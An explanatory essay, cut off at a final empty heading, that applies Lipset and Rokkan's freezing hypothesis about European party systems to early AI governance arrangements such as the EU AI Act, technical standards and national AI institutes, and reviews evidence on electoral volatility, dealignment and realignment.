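# Will Early AI Governance Arrangements Freeze as Party Systems Did?

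## What it would mean for AI governance to freeze

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, public bodies and promises through which governments, companies and international organisations try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Nearly all of it is new. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of the other well-known pieces date from 2023 or later. It is an open question whether these early choices will still be in place decades from now, after the technology and the politics behind them have changed.

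Political science has a famous case of that kind of persistence. In *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967), the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan argued that the party systems of Western Europe in the 1960s still reflected the social conflicts of the 1920s. Their claim became known as the freezing hypothesis.

If AI governance freezes as party systems did, work on it now will matter more than work done later. Suppose lawmakers have a one-in-five chance each year of replacing a certain rule. The rule will last five years on average. If the chance is one in fifty, it will last fifty years on average, so the effects of a month's work on the rule will last ten times as long, whether that work improves the rule or makes it worse.

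*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) concludes that the timing of AI regulation matters as much as its content, because established paths are hard to reverse. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of American legislative hearings held in 2023 and 2024, focuses on early discussions for a similar reason. It quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that after the first commitments "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". The philosopher William MacAskill makes the broadest version of the argument, comparing all of present-day society to molten glass that may soon cool and set. Crooked Timber's review *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) counts "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the contentious claims in MacAskill's book.

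The worry that mistakes will last is at least as serious as the hope that improvements will. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of international organisations to warn that a central AI body that never works well but never quite collapses could get in the way of better efforts. They thought locking in an inadequate body might be worse than having no central body.

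### Party systems and cleavages

A party system is the set of parties that compete for votes in a country, along with their usual pattern of rivalry and alliance. It can outlast any one party. If a socialist party collapses and a new socialist party wins its voters, the system barely changes.

A cleavage is a lasting social division that has a group identity and an organisation, usually a party, to represent it. Most social differences never become cleavages. Drivers and cyclists quarrel in every large city, for example, but they don't form parties or pass the division on to their children. Religion did become a cleavage in the Netherlands. According to Lipset and Rokkan, Dutch Catholics and orthodox Protestants each lived within a separate network of associations, which kept members loyal and sheltered them from rival messages. Church movements elsewhere in Europe also built their own schools,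 trade unions, sports clubs and newspapers.

No one inherits loyalty to a technical standard from their parents, so AI rules lack the deep attachments that support party systems. But the two might persist through the same mechanism. Once an arrangement is in place, it can give some people a reason to keep it, and those people may still be there after the original reason for it has gone.

### The kinds of AI arrangement

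"Arrangement" is a convenient word for any organisation, rule, category, standard or commitment that people have set up to govern AI. The main kinds are these:

- Statutes, which legislatures pass. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) records.
- Legal categories, the boxes into which a law sorts things. Since 2024 EU law has had a "high-risk" box, which holds recruitment software and AI-based medical software among other things, and strict duties apply to whatever falls inside it.
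- Technical standards, which set out an agreed way of doing something. ISO/IEC (2023), a partnership of two international standards organisations, published the first standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, in December of that year.
- Public institutes. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was the first government-backed body of its type, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the policy database of an intergovernmental economic organisation.
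- Voluntary commitments, which companies make without a law that compels them. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave the Biden administration a set of safety promises, which it published in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.
- International bodies. The United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members, in August 2025.

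### Freezing and mere survival

An arrangement freezes when effects it creates keep its main features in place after the conditions that produced it have gone. Age alone is therefore not enough to show that an arrangement has frozen. Britain founded the Met Office, its national weather service, in 1854 to serve shipping. It survives because ships, and now aircraft, still need forecasts, and the government would have to replace it if it closed.

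A voting rule can itself create resistance to reform by helping to elect the people who then block it. In the German Empire, a candidate for parliament needed an absolute majority, if necessary in a second round, which Lipset and Rokkan call the highest possible barrier to a rising party. The rule left the Socialists with fewer seats than their votes would have suggested. Such a rule is hard to change because the parties it favours have a large say in the decision. In Lipset and Rokkan's account, the decisive moves towards easier entry across Europe came more from divisions among the old parties than from pressure by the new mass movements.

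Survival by neglect is not freezing either. A statute that nobody enforces or remembers may stay on the books for a century, but a legislature could quickly repeal it without resistance.

The definition needs to be applied with some care. Lybeck (1985), in *Is the Lipset-Rokkan Hypothesis Testable?*, reviewed the attempts to test the original hypothesis and concluded that Lipset and Rokkan's wording made it untestable. A hypothesis about AI governance freezing could easily have the same problem. If any surviving fragment of a law counts as proof of freezing, and any amendment counts as proof against it, both sides can always claim to be right.

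The remedy is to say beforehand which features are the main ones. For the AI Act, sorting systems by risk is surely a main feature, and the start date of a given duty is not. The EU has already made one substantive amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026. The most significant change, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), was to postpone the duties on many high-risk systems. The delay matters to the companies concerned, but it leaves the high-risk category in place.

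### Organisation, category and function

It also matters what has frozen. Lipset and Rokkan noticed that the "party alternatives" facing voters were older than most of the voters, and that "in remarkably many cases" the party organisations were too. The alternatives can outlast the organisations, so a voter may face the same choice as her grandmother, between a Catholic party and a socialist one, even if both parties have since merged, split or changed their names.

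Scholars who study how governments close things down make a similar distinction. *Public policy termination*, published by the American research institute RAND, distinguishes ending a government function from ending an organisation. *Does Governmental Termination Exist?* also includes policies and programmes, and notes that academics have mostly studied how organisations end.

In AI governance, it helps to distinguish organisations, categories and functions. An organisation has staff, a budget and a name. A category is a distinction that a rule makes between kinds of things. A function is what an organisation or category does, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or determining which products need an inspection.

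In an invented case, a country creates a Chatbot Office in 2025. The law defines a "conversational system" as software that answers a person in writing, and the Office checks whether such software gives dangerous medical advice. By 2040 hardly anyone types questions to software, and Parliament has closed the Office and handed its checks to the medicines regulator. But hospital contracts, insurance policies and a tax credit still use the term "conversational system", and whenever a minister tries to abolish the category, the firms that receive the credit object and the minister gives up. The category has frozen, although the organisation has gone and another body now performs the function.

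A neighbouring country copied the same law in the same year. Its parliament has since repealed the definition, but the Office survives because the town that hosts it fights every proposal to close it. Its staff now license delivery robots. Only the second country has frozen if we count offices, and only the first has if we compare legal definitions.

Something a little like this has happened in Britain, on a much smaller scale. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and had a new team working on criminal misuse. The organisation continued, but its function shifted. People who want a particular safeguard to last should care mostly about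 the function, and an organisation's survival is weak evidence that its function has survived.

### Five questions to ask of an arrangement

The oldest of these AI arrangements are only a few years old, so their history alone cannot show freezing. Lipset and Rokkan looked back over some forty years that included fascism and a world war. The AI Act has been in force for a little over two years, and most of the conditions that produced it are still present, so even an unaltered Act would not yet be evidence of freezing.

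Predictions that AI governance will lock in therefore lean heavily on general theory. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) calls for evaluating AI arrangements before dependence on them becomes hard to undo, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) claims that early technical and governance choices leave durable traces. Both cite a 2000 article by the political scientist Paul Pierson on path dependence in politics in general. Path dependence is a process in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely. The theory may well be right, but it does not show which AI arrangements will still exist in five years.

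A more useful approach is to look at each arrangement for features that would hold it in place. Five questions cover most of them:

1. Who is organised to defend the arrangement?
2. What have others built on it?
3. How many actors must agree to change it?
4. How easily can a rival enter?
5. Does it rest on a quantity that moves with the technology?

It matters most that the defenders are organised. A rule that keeps two hundred consultants in work will have more people speaking for it than one that helps millions slightly, which may have none. The most committed defenders are often an organisation's own employees. *A theory of termination in the policy process* (DeLeon, 1977) gives six reasons why government organisations and policies last so long. It also proposes giving agencies incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end the deficient ones, which suggests that agencies don't usually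 do this on their own.

People who don't care about an arrangement can still build on it. They write it into contracts, train staff in it, or refer to it in other laws, and changing it then costs them money. *Why do we need social singularity?* attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others. Firms may also design their products around a legal category. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* treats this as a weakness of regulation, since a product can meet the formal requirement and still do the harm the requirement was meant to prevent. Designing products this way also helps the category persist, because a firm whose product falls on the right side of a legal line will not want the line to move.

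The number of actors who must agree to a change varies widely. A company can drop a voluntary promise on its own. The AI Act needed a proposal from the Commission and then the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. Lipset and Rokkan similarly asked whether winning an election gives a party the power to make major structural changes, or whether checks elsewhere in the system stop it. Requiring many actors to agree slows change but does not rule it out. The EU amended the AI Act within two years of its entry into force.

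Rivals matter because an arrangement can lose its importance without anyone repealing it. Lipset and Rokkan asked whether a new movement could win seats on its own or had to join an older and larger one. Even under generous rules, somebody has to do the work of founding a new party, and *Notes on the 'Freezing Hypothesis'* cites this collective-action problem among would-be founders as a reason why it is puzzling that new parties appear at all. In AI governance, the equivalent of a new party might be a second standards organisation or a competing international body. Writing a rival standard is fairly easy, but persuading firms to switch to it is harder, especially if they have already built on the old one.

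Strong defenders, heavy dependence, many required signatures and few rivals all make freezing more likely. A moving quantity works differently, because it can change what a rule does while the wording stays the same. For example, a law might apply to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. As developers use more computation, the law catches more models, and as they learn to do more with less, it misses some that it was meant to catch. Political scientists call this drift. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025) warns that fixed categories leave gaps through which new systems escape oversight, and proposes thresholds that regulators would adjust as evidence comes in. Without such adjustment, a category could freeze on paper while its function drifted away from what lawmakers intended.

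## European party systems from the 1920s to the 1960s

Lipset and Rokkan explained why each Western European country ended up with the parties it did, and argued that those parties, once established, lasted. Later research has supported their explanation more than their claim that the parties lasted.

### Two revolutions and four cleavages

Lipset and Rokkan traced the main divisions in European politics to two upheavals. The National Revolution, which began in France, produced centralised states that imposed common standards on everyone within their borders. The Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain, created new economic interests that clashed with the old ones. Two cleavages came out of each:

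- Centre against periphery: state-builders in the capital clashed with regions and minorities that had their own language, religion or ethnic identity.
- State against church: the fundamental quarrel was over who would control the schools.
- Land against industry: landowners and farmers opposed the rising industrialists of the towns.
- Owners against workers: wage-earners formed unions, and socialist and labour parties followed.

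Not every conflict produced a party. The Lutheran churches had long acted as agents of the state, so they had no reason to resist compulsory schooling. In Catholic and religiously mixed countries, state control of the schools provoked mass protests that gave rise to religious parties. Nordic farmers, who resented city officials and merchants, founded agrarian parties. In France, Italy and Spain, the conflict between town and country rarely led to a separate party.

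Lipset and Rokkan condensed this history into a model with three turning points. At the Reformation, a state either took control of its national church or stayed allied with Rome. After 1789, it either did or did not face a serious Catholic opponent in the struggle over mass education. During early industrialisation, its leaders sided with either landed or urban interests. Two possible outcomes at each point give eight possible types of party system.

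The model omits the conflict between owners and workers because that conflict did little to explain why countries differed. Every country in Western Europe developed working-class parties, and in Lipset and Rokkan's view, the decisive differences between party systems already existed when those parties formed.

### How new parties got in

A new movement had to cross four thresholds to gain power. The authorities had to tolerate opposition and give the movement's supporters the vote. The movement then had to win seats, alone or within an older party, and overcome any checks on majority rule.

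By about 1920 most of these countries had given the vote to all men, and many had given it to women too. But the older parties still controlled the rules for turning votes into seats. In Norway the Left, a party of radicals and farmers, introduced a two-round voting system in 1906. In 1915 the Labour party won 32 per cent of the votes but barely 15 per cent of the seats. The Left did not agree to change the system until 1921, and Lipset and Rokkan thought it agreed largely because it feared it would decline rapidly if Labour kept growing.

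Older parties elsewhere also changed the electoral rules to save themselves. Under proportional representation, a party's share of the seats follows its share of the votes, so a shrinking party can survive. This system saved the Belgian Liberals after a wider franchise had squeezed them between Labour and the Catholics. Swedish farmers and Conservatives accepted votes for all men only on condition that proportional representation was adopted too.

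Labour broke through even though Britain kept its old voting system. It had never won more than 42 of the 670 seats before the First World War, but it won 142 in 1922. The Liberals and Conservatives had kept competing with each other instead of uniting against Labour, which kept the barrier it faced in practice fairly low.

Lipset and Rokkan therefore warned against treating voting rules as the cause and party systems as the effect. Each influences the other, an example of what the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called a causal loop.

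### Why later parties found so little room

In the years around the First World War, European parties competed for millions of new voters who did not yet belong to any party. Universal suffrage was a one-time expansion, so once most of these voters had settled on a party, a new party could grow only by taking supporters from others. Lipset and Rokkan called this the narrowing of the "support market".

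The parties that lasted best had built mass organisations and established themselves in local government before the final drive to mobilise voters. Where both the left and its opponents had done this nationwide, hardly any room remained for new parties. This was true both in Scandinavia, where small parties could win seats fairly easily, and in Britain, where it was hard.

New parties had more room where conservatives had relied on local influence instead of building national organisations. In France, the mass parties were on the left, and the right stayed open to newcomers. In Germany before Hitler, the Catholic Centre party was the only true mass organisation to the right of the Social Democrats, so Protestant conservatives had no comparable organisation to hold their voters. Austria developed three well-organised camps early, and its party system changed very little between the Empire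 and the republic founded after the Second World War. Italy had no responsive party system until 1919, which left too little time for one to freeze before Mussolini's March on Rome three years later.

These comparisons are the essay's best evidence for a mechanism, since persistence varies much more with organisation than with voting rules. But they cover only a handful of countries, and Lipset and Rokkan knew the outcomes when they chose them. They also argued that in France, Germany and Italy the continuity of the alternatives was as striking as the disruption of the organisations. The return of Italian socialists and Catholics after fascism gives this some support, but the argument makes their claim about freezing harder to refute, because a party system can count as frozen even when its organisations were disrupted.

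Inherited loyalty is the least supported part of the argument. Lipset and Rokkan asked how parties had renewed their following from one generation to the next through fascism and the Second World War, and admitted that they had no straightforward answer. Scholars knew much less about how parties ran themselves than about who voted for them. Forty years later, *Notes on the 'Freezing Hypothesis'* argued that researchers had still made little effort to explain why party systems had frozen.

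For AI governance, the most useful comparison is between Britain and Scandinavia. If the pattern it shows holds more widely, well-organised incumbents on all sides keep newcomers out more reliably than formal barriers do. Many of Europe's parties had existed for decades before the 1920s, but they became hard to dislodge only after they had enrolled most of the electorate. Similarly, an AI rule might become hard to change only once most of the firms, auditors and agencies it affects had organised their work around it, which could be years after it came into force.

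### What exactly froze?

The political scientist Peter Mair returned to the hypothesis in a 2001 book chapter and asked what had frozen. He considered the cleavages, the parties as organisations, and the pattern of competition, meaning which parties compete with which others for control of the government. He leaned towards the pattern of competition.

From 1945 until Lipset and Rokkan published in 1967, either Labour or the Conservatives governed Britain, always alone. Their shares of the vote rose and fell, but voters who wanted to influence who governed had the same choice each time. According to Casal Bértoa and Enyedi, Mair thought competition between two camps necessarily centres on the choice of a government, while contests among many parties leave more room for expressing an ideology or a group identity. Casal Bértoa and Enyedi also found that systems with two camps tend to be more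 stable and more closed, meaning outsiders rarely get into government. This persistence doesn't depend on deep loyalty, so it is a better model for AI rules than Dutch Catholics' attachment to their party.

Early tests of the freezing hypothesis mostly measured votes. In 1970 Richard Rose and Derek Urwin examined 142 elections in 19 countries between 1945 and 1969 and looked for parties whose vote share had risen or fallen by at least a quarter of a percentage point a year. Most parties showed no such trend, including 80 per cent of those in Scandinavia. Other scholars took this as support for the hypothesis.

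Lybeck thought the test proved very little. The Swedish People's Party won 12.9 per cent of the vote in 1944, 22.8 per cent in 1948 and 14.3 per cent in 1968. The party clearly declined if the count starts in 1948, but not if it starts in 1944. A study that begins after 1945 also cannot show that anything has lasted since the 1920s.

More fundamentally, Lybeck read Lipset and Rokkan as claiming that a party system tends to return to its old shape after a disturbance, and he objected that they had never said vote shares would stay constant. On that reading, a party's terrible result in one election, or in several, would not count against the hypothesis.

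### Movement within and between blocs

*Identity, Competition and Electoral Availability* (Bartolini and Mair 2007, first published in 1990) uses two measures of electoral volatility, the net share of votes that changes hands between parties from one election to the next. Total volatility counts every net shift between parties. Bloc volatility counts only net shifts across a cleavage line, in this case the one between working-class parties and all others. If a tenth of the electorate moves from the communists to the social democrats, total volatility is high, but bloc volatility is zero.

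Their data covered 303 elections in 13 countries between 1885 and 1985. According to Pierre's (1992) review of the book, they found that European electorates had become more stable over the century, and that this trend was even clearer in voters' movement between parties on opposite sides of the class line than in total volatility. Parties came to compete less over class, while class became more a part of how voters saw themselves.

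The book also tested some of the mechanisms behind freezing. Volatility was lower where parties and trade unions were strong, where religious or linguistic groups divided society, and where the parties on either side of the class line stood far apart. It was higher where there were more parties, and after countries extended the vote or changed their electoral system. Together these factors explained about 45 per cent of the variation in volatility. This is fairly good support for the idea that organisation holds voters in place, and that an influx of new voters makes a party system less stable until parties have absorbed them.

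Pierre praised the book but questioned some of its methods. Volatility measures net change, so it misses a thousand voters leaving a party if another thousand join it. Bartolini and Mair knew this, and estimated that net volatility has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the movement of individual voters, which is useful but far from exact. They also dropped unusual cases in several places to strengthen a correlation, and Pierre could not always see why.

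Bartolini and Mair found that the exceptional period of the century was the steady 1950s, rather than the 1980s, when commentators worried about how restless voters had become. Lipset and Rokkan published soon after that unusually calm decade and may have taken it for the normal state of things.

### A test on 353 elections

Most scholars had tested the freezing hypothesis on the decades after the 1960s and assumed that it held for the period it described, the 1920s to the 1960s. Emanuele and Marino (2025) examined that earlier period in *Lipset and Rokkan meet data*, published in the 2026 volume of *West European Politics*. The article covers 353 elections in 17 countries, starting with Belgium's in 1870 and ending in 1967. It leaves out elections under non-democratic rule, such as Italy's in 1924.

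The count included 198 parties, each of which spoke for the side of a cleavage that challenged the state-builders or employers. They formed four blocs: regional and minority parties, religious parties, agrarian parties, and the socialist, communist and labour parties.

They then scored each cleavage at each election on an index from 0 to 100. The index combines the bloc's share of the vote with its stability, measured by how few votes had crossed the cleavage line since the previous election. They adjusted the stability part for the size of the bloc, because a net shift of four percentage points is half the support of a bloc with 8 per cent of the vote but a tenth of the support of one with 40 per cent. They combined and standardised the two parts, then rescaled the result. A cleavage scores zero if no party has taken it up, and only a bloc that is both large and steady scores high.

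If the hypothesis is right, the scores should have stayed about the same from the 1920s to the 1960s. The table gives the average score for each cleavage and the difference between each later decade and the 1920s, after allowing for constant differences between countries.

| Cleavage | Countries with such parties | Average score, 1920–67 | 1930s | 1940s | 1950s | 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
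| Class | 17 | 73 | +3.3 | +12.5 | +12.8 | +12.8 |
| State and church | 14 | 31.5 | −0.2 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +4.2 |
| Urban and rural | 13 | 28.2 | +2.7 | −6.4 | −8.0 | −6.1 |
| Centre and periphery | 9 | 12 | +0.5 | −4.6 | −2.3 | −2.6 |

The class cleavage score rose by almost 13 points, far more than chance would explain. Nearly all of the rise had happened by the 1940s, and the score hardly moved after that. On these figures, class politics settled, but about twenty years later than Lipset and Rokkan thought.

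The religious score rose in the 1940s and then fell part of the way back. The rural score dropped until the 1950s and then recovered slightly. For these two cleavages and the regional one, the difference between the 1920s and the 1960s could be due to chance. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the estimates are imprecise. Given the usual margin of error, the rural score could have fallen by more than 13 points or risen a little.

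Countries also differed widely around these averages. The regional cleavage looks the most stable of the four on average, but its score rose by 26 points in Italy and 19 in the United Kingdom and fell by 25 in Germany and 22 in Finland. The religious score rose by 48 points in Norway and 45 in France. The rural score fell by more than 30 points in Ireland and Germany. Belgium and Switzerland come closest to what Lipset and Rokkan described, with no statistically clear change on any cleavage.

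Lipset and Rokkan had tied freezing to the extension of the vote, which came at different times in different countries, so the 1920s may be the wrong starting point for some of them. Emanuele and Marino therefore also ran a more generous test, comparing the periods before and after all men had the vote. The religious and class scores still rose after they should have settled. Dropping the three countries that the original essay had not discussed also made little difference.

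Lipset and Rokkan's account of origins did better. Emanuele and Marino drew ten predictions from it about where each cleavage would be strong, and the data supported six. Religious parties did well where there were many Catholics, and class parties where there was a strong industrial working class. Agrarian parties did badly in highly urban countries and where the Catholic Church was powerful, perhaps because the Church already looked after farmers' interests. One prediction that failed was that small family farms favour agrarian parties and large estates hold them back, an idea to which Lipset and Rokkan had given a lot of weight.

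### How much of the hypothesis is left

Emanuele and Marino concluded that it is "rather hard to claim" that Western European politics was electorally frozen in these decades. The low averages for three of the cleavages are probably their weakest evidence against freezing. A cleavage scores zero on their index in any country where no party represents it, and regional parties, for example, existed in only nine of the 17 countries. Lybeck had already pointed out that Lipset and Rokkan never expected all four cleavages in every country.

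The rise in the class score may also be compatible with a stable party structure, since vote shares can move without changing the structure. Labour became one of Britain's two main parties in 1922 and won a large majority in 1945, and this growth helps to explain why the British class score rose by 16 points between the 1920s and the 1960s. But British voters chose mainly between Labour and the Conservatives in both decades, so Britain fits the hypothesis well if the hypothesis is about the choices on offer.

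Emanuele and Marino can reply that Lipset and Rokkan wrote about cleavages that had consolidated, and a bloc that is still gaining voters has not consolidated yet. But in France and Norway, the parties on offer changed as well as their vote shares. The religious score rose so much in both countries because new religious parties appeared after the choices had supposedly frozen. Norway's Christian People's Party first stood for parliament in 1933, and French Catholics founded the Popular Republican Movement in 1944.

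The loose version of the hypothesis holds in most of Western Europe. The main parties of the 1960s still competed along lines visible in the 1920s, although the blocs had grown or shrunk and some countries had acquired new parties. The strict version, in which voters' attachments stayed fixed for forty years, fails in most places. Predictions that AI governance will freeze as party systems did should therefore use the loose version. Under it, the EU's high-risk category would count as frozen if legislators could no longer get rid of it, even if the number of products in it tripled.

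The essay has still kept its influence. Fifty years after the essay was published, *Party systems and voter alignments* (2017) called its model the most popular explanation of why party systems last. In *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*, Hooghe and Marks (2024) defend the idea of cleavages but say the belief that the party systems of the mid-1960s were more or less frozen turned out to be wrong. They argue that people who pay little attention to politics may still lean one way because of their education, gender or work.

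## How party systems thawed after the 1960s

Party systems that had seemed frozen in 1967 soon began to change. In Denmark's election of December 1973, the number of parties in parliament rose from five to ten. The Progress Party, a year-old movement against income tax, came second with 15.9 per cent of the vote. Pedersen (1979) recalled in *The Dynamics of European Party Systems* that many political scientists of the 1960s had thought such systems inherently stable. In the same article, Pedersen introduced what became researchers' standard measure of change in party systems.

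### Pedersen's volatility index

The index starts from the change in each party's share of the vote since the previous election. Add up these changes, ignoring the minus signs, and divide by two:

volatility = ½ × (|change for party 1| + |change for party 2| + … + |change for party *n*|)

The sum is divided by two because every point that one party loses is gained by another, and so is counted twice.

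Suppose three parties win 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the vote. At the next election they win 30, 35 and 20 per cent, and a new party wins the other 15. The changes are 10, 0, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 30. Volatility is half that total, or 15. If the same people voted both times, at least 15 per cent of them must have switched parties.

The index could also reach 15 if votes moved from one old party to another, which would disturb the party system much less. Researchers therefore split the index into parts. In *Dataset of Electoral Volatility in the European Parliament elections since 1979*, Emanuele and Marino (2024) use the term regeneration for volatility caused by parties entering or leaving the system, with 1 per cent of the national vote as the threshold. Alteration is volatility among parties that were above the threshold in both elections. In the earlier example, regeneration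 and alteration are each 7.5.

That split can make new parties look less important than they are. The new party in the example made all the net gains, yet regeneration is only half of the total because the old parties' losses count as alteration. Regeneration can exceed half only if some parties also disappear.

Emanuele and Marino are also cautious about what they count as new. When a minority breaks away from a party, they record the result as alteration. They therefore treated the party that Sahra Wagenknecht founded in Germany in 2024 as a split from The Left, although it had a new name and a separate organisation.

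### When the thaw began

Scholars argued for decades about whether the 1970s had brought real change. As late as 1993, Peter Mair called the image of electoral change "largely mythical". Part of the disagreement came from differences in method, as Drummond (2006) argued in *Electoral Volatility and Party Decline in Western Democracies*.

In *Towards turbulent times*, Chiaramonte and Emanuele examined 324 elections in 19 countries between 1945 and 2015 and found that competition between parties had been getting less stable and less predictable since the 1970s. Emanuele's *Dataset of Electoral Volatility in Western Europe*, last updated in November 2025, extends the underlying record to 2023 and covers 20 countries.

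The sharpest change came after 2010. Puleo's *Book Review* (2023) of a later book by Chiaramonte and Emanuele reports that about 40 per cent of elections since then combined high total volatility with high regeneration. About 70 per cent of those elections came in clusters, so most were not isolated upsets.

Mair thought the pattern of competition for government had frozen, but volatility measures only shifts in votes. Chiaramonte, Emanuele and Improta (2025), in *Party system types and the decline of systemness in Western Europe*, tested that pattern directly. They counted the "poles" in each parliament, meaning the parties or alliances that voters could see as possible governments, and noted which party led each one. They classified a country as having a party system if the number of poles and their leading parties stayed the same for three parliaments in a row, and a "party non-system"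 otherwise.

In the 1960s a given parliament had a 14 per cent chance of belonging to a non-system. That chance was still below 20 per cent in the 1980s but had reached 50 per cent by the 2010s. Since 1989, 11 of the 20 countries have had non-systems in at least half of their parliaments. Only Iceland and Switzerland have had a settled pattern throughout. The rule of three parliaments may exaggerate the recent change somewhat, because a pattern that formed in 2018 has hardly had time to qualify.

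How stable Belgium's party system looks depends on the measure. By this test, Belgium has not had a settled party system since the Second World War. But in Emanuele and Marino's study of the period before 1967, it was one of the two countries that came closest to Lipset and Rokkan's description. Both findings can be right, because voters can stay in their Catholic, socialist and liberal camps while the alternatives for government keep changing.

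### Looser ties or new ones?

The two main explanations of the thaw are dealignment, in which voters' ties to parties weakened and no new ties replaced them, and realignment, in which voters formed new ties along a new social division. A dealigned electorate should stay fluid, while a realigned one might freeze again around different parties.

The debate was under way by 1984, when Russell Dalton, Scott Flanagan and Paul Allen Beck published *Electoral Change in Advanced Industrial Democracies*. In *Cleavage Formation in the 21st Century* (2024), Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues describe it as an early work suggesting that education, economic modernisation and changing values were rearranging the links between voters and parties instead of dissolving them.

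The old ties between social groups and parties weakened after the 1960s. *Cleavage theory meets Europe's crises* (Hooghe and Marks, 2017) cites a study of 14 countries in which social background explained about 20 per cent of the variation in left-wing voting in the 1960s, but only about 12 per cent in the 1980s. Trade unions and churches also reached fewer people and had less influence on those they did reach. The ties had never been complete, though, as about a third of British manual workers voted Liberal or Conservative even in the 1950s and 1960s.

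In their later article on education, Hooghe and Marks measure the change with an index that subtracts a group's share of the whole electorate from its share of a party's voters. If workers are 80 per cent of a party's voters and 50 per cent of the electorate, the party scores 30. The table applies the index to industrial workers in two of Europe's best-known labour parties. The figures are percentages of survey respondents, including people who did not vote. The 2020 surveys refer to elections held in 2017.

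| | German Social Democrats, 1957 | German Social Democrats, 2020 | Norwegian Labour, 1957 | Norwegian Labour, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of the electorate | 47.4 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 11.7 |
| Workers' share of the party's voters | 74.8 | 16.6 | 63.4 | 9.4 |
| Index (difference) | 27.4 | 1.9 | 18.5 | −2.3 |
| Share of workers who voted for the party | 34.3 | 29.0 | 69.5 | 19.4 |
| Share of all respondents who voted for the party | 21.7 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 24.2 |

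In Germany the working class shrank by about two-thirds, and workers ended up only slightly more likely than other people to vote Social Democrat. On these figures, either change alone would have cut the party's score from 27.4 to below 9. So the thaw did not depend on workers changing how they voted. A party can keep much of its appeal to a group and still lose its social base if the group shrinks.

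The evidence for realignment comes mainly from newer parties. Hooghe and Marks compared green and socially liberal parties with nationalist and traditionalist ones in eight countries, using surveys of more than half a million people. In 1975 the two groups differed by 10.1 points on an index of how over-represented highly educated people were among their voters. By 2020 the gap was 41 points, with highly educated people over-represented by 20.5 points among voters for the green and socially liberal parties and under-represented by the same amount among voters for the nationalist and traditionalist ones. Over the same period, the gap between mainstream left and right parties in their share of workers fell from 10.9 points to 2.9.

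Hooghe and Marks trace the new division to an information economy that rewards education and leaves people without it more exposed to automation and offshoring. Most people finish their education by early adulthood, and it affects their work and social circle for decades. Education could therefore sustain political loyalties without the unions and churches that sustained the old ones.

A score of 20.5 is slightly higher than Norwegian Labour's in 1957, but Labour won almost half the vote that year. The newer parties are much smaller, and a small party can more easily draw its voters from one group. Voters of mainstream left and right parties now have roughly the same mix of education as the population. The figures therefore fit realignment among the newer parties and dealignment among the mainstream ones.

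Bornschier and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the two accounts. Using surveys from Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, they argue that voters often change parties but seldom move between ideological blocs. Someone who leaves the social democrats for the greens adds to volatility while staying in the same bloc. Hooghe and Marks treat dealignment as an interval between one cleavage and the next.

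Scholars have not settled whether party systems have realigned. Wagner (2026), in *The next realignment of party systems*, finds evidence of persistent class voting, a strong new cultural division and growing fragmentation all at once, and calls for clearer definitions and better measures. The case for realignment would be much stronger if the education gap outlasted the generation of voters in which it opened.

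### Why new parties carried the change

A 2017 article by Hooghe and Marks describes a broader conflict, which they call the transnational cleavage. It sets people who welcome openness and international cooperation against people who want to defend national ways of life from immigration, foreign trade and outside rule. Hooghe and Marks trace its origins to reforms of the early 1990s, including the Maastricht Treaty, which gave the European Union much wider powers and made it easier to work in another member country. The euro crisis and the migration crisis of 2015 then pushed the conflict to the centre of politics. The share of people in a Europe-wide survey who named immigration as one of their country's two most important issues rose from 15 per cent in spring 2014 to 28 per cent two years later.

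Established parties mostly kept their positions instead of moving to meet these voters. Hooghe and Marks used surveys in which experts placed 215 parties from 24 countries on a seven-point scale of support for European integration. Between one survey and the next, 90.1 per cent of the parties moved by less than a point. On immigration, only three of 140 parties moved by more than two points between 2006 and 2014.

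An established party can adjust its policy on a single issue, but a new cleavage ties several issues together, and moving on all of them would threaten the party's identity. Its activists usually joined because they liked its existing programme, its leaders tend to choose successors who agree with them, and voters remember what it used to stand for. In 2014 only seven of 112 mainstream parties opposed European integration, so voters who opposed it had to look outside the mainstream. Mainstream parties' average vote share fell from 75 per cent in each country's first election after 2000 to 64 per cent by the start of 2017.

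The expert surveys may overstate how rigid parties are. Party manifestos show more movement, and experts may be recording a party's long-standing reputation instead of its latest position. Hooghe and Marks acknowledge this, but point out that voters' placements of the parties are also very stable. Some old parties may have changed their policies without persuading anyone that they had, which would have left new parties with about the same chance of winning voters as if the old ones had not changed.

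Party systems usually change through new parties, but sometimes they change through old ones. The Swiss People's Party grew out of an old farmers' party and moved to the radical right in the 1990s. According to Chiaramonte and colleagues, it has been the only pole in Swiss politics since 2007. In the United States, the education divide runs between the Republicans and the Democrats, both more than 150 years old.

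### How far barriers to entry mattered

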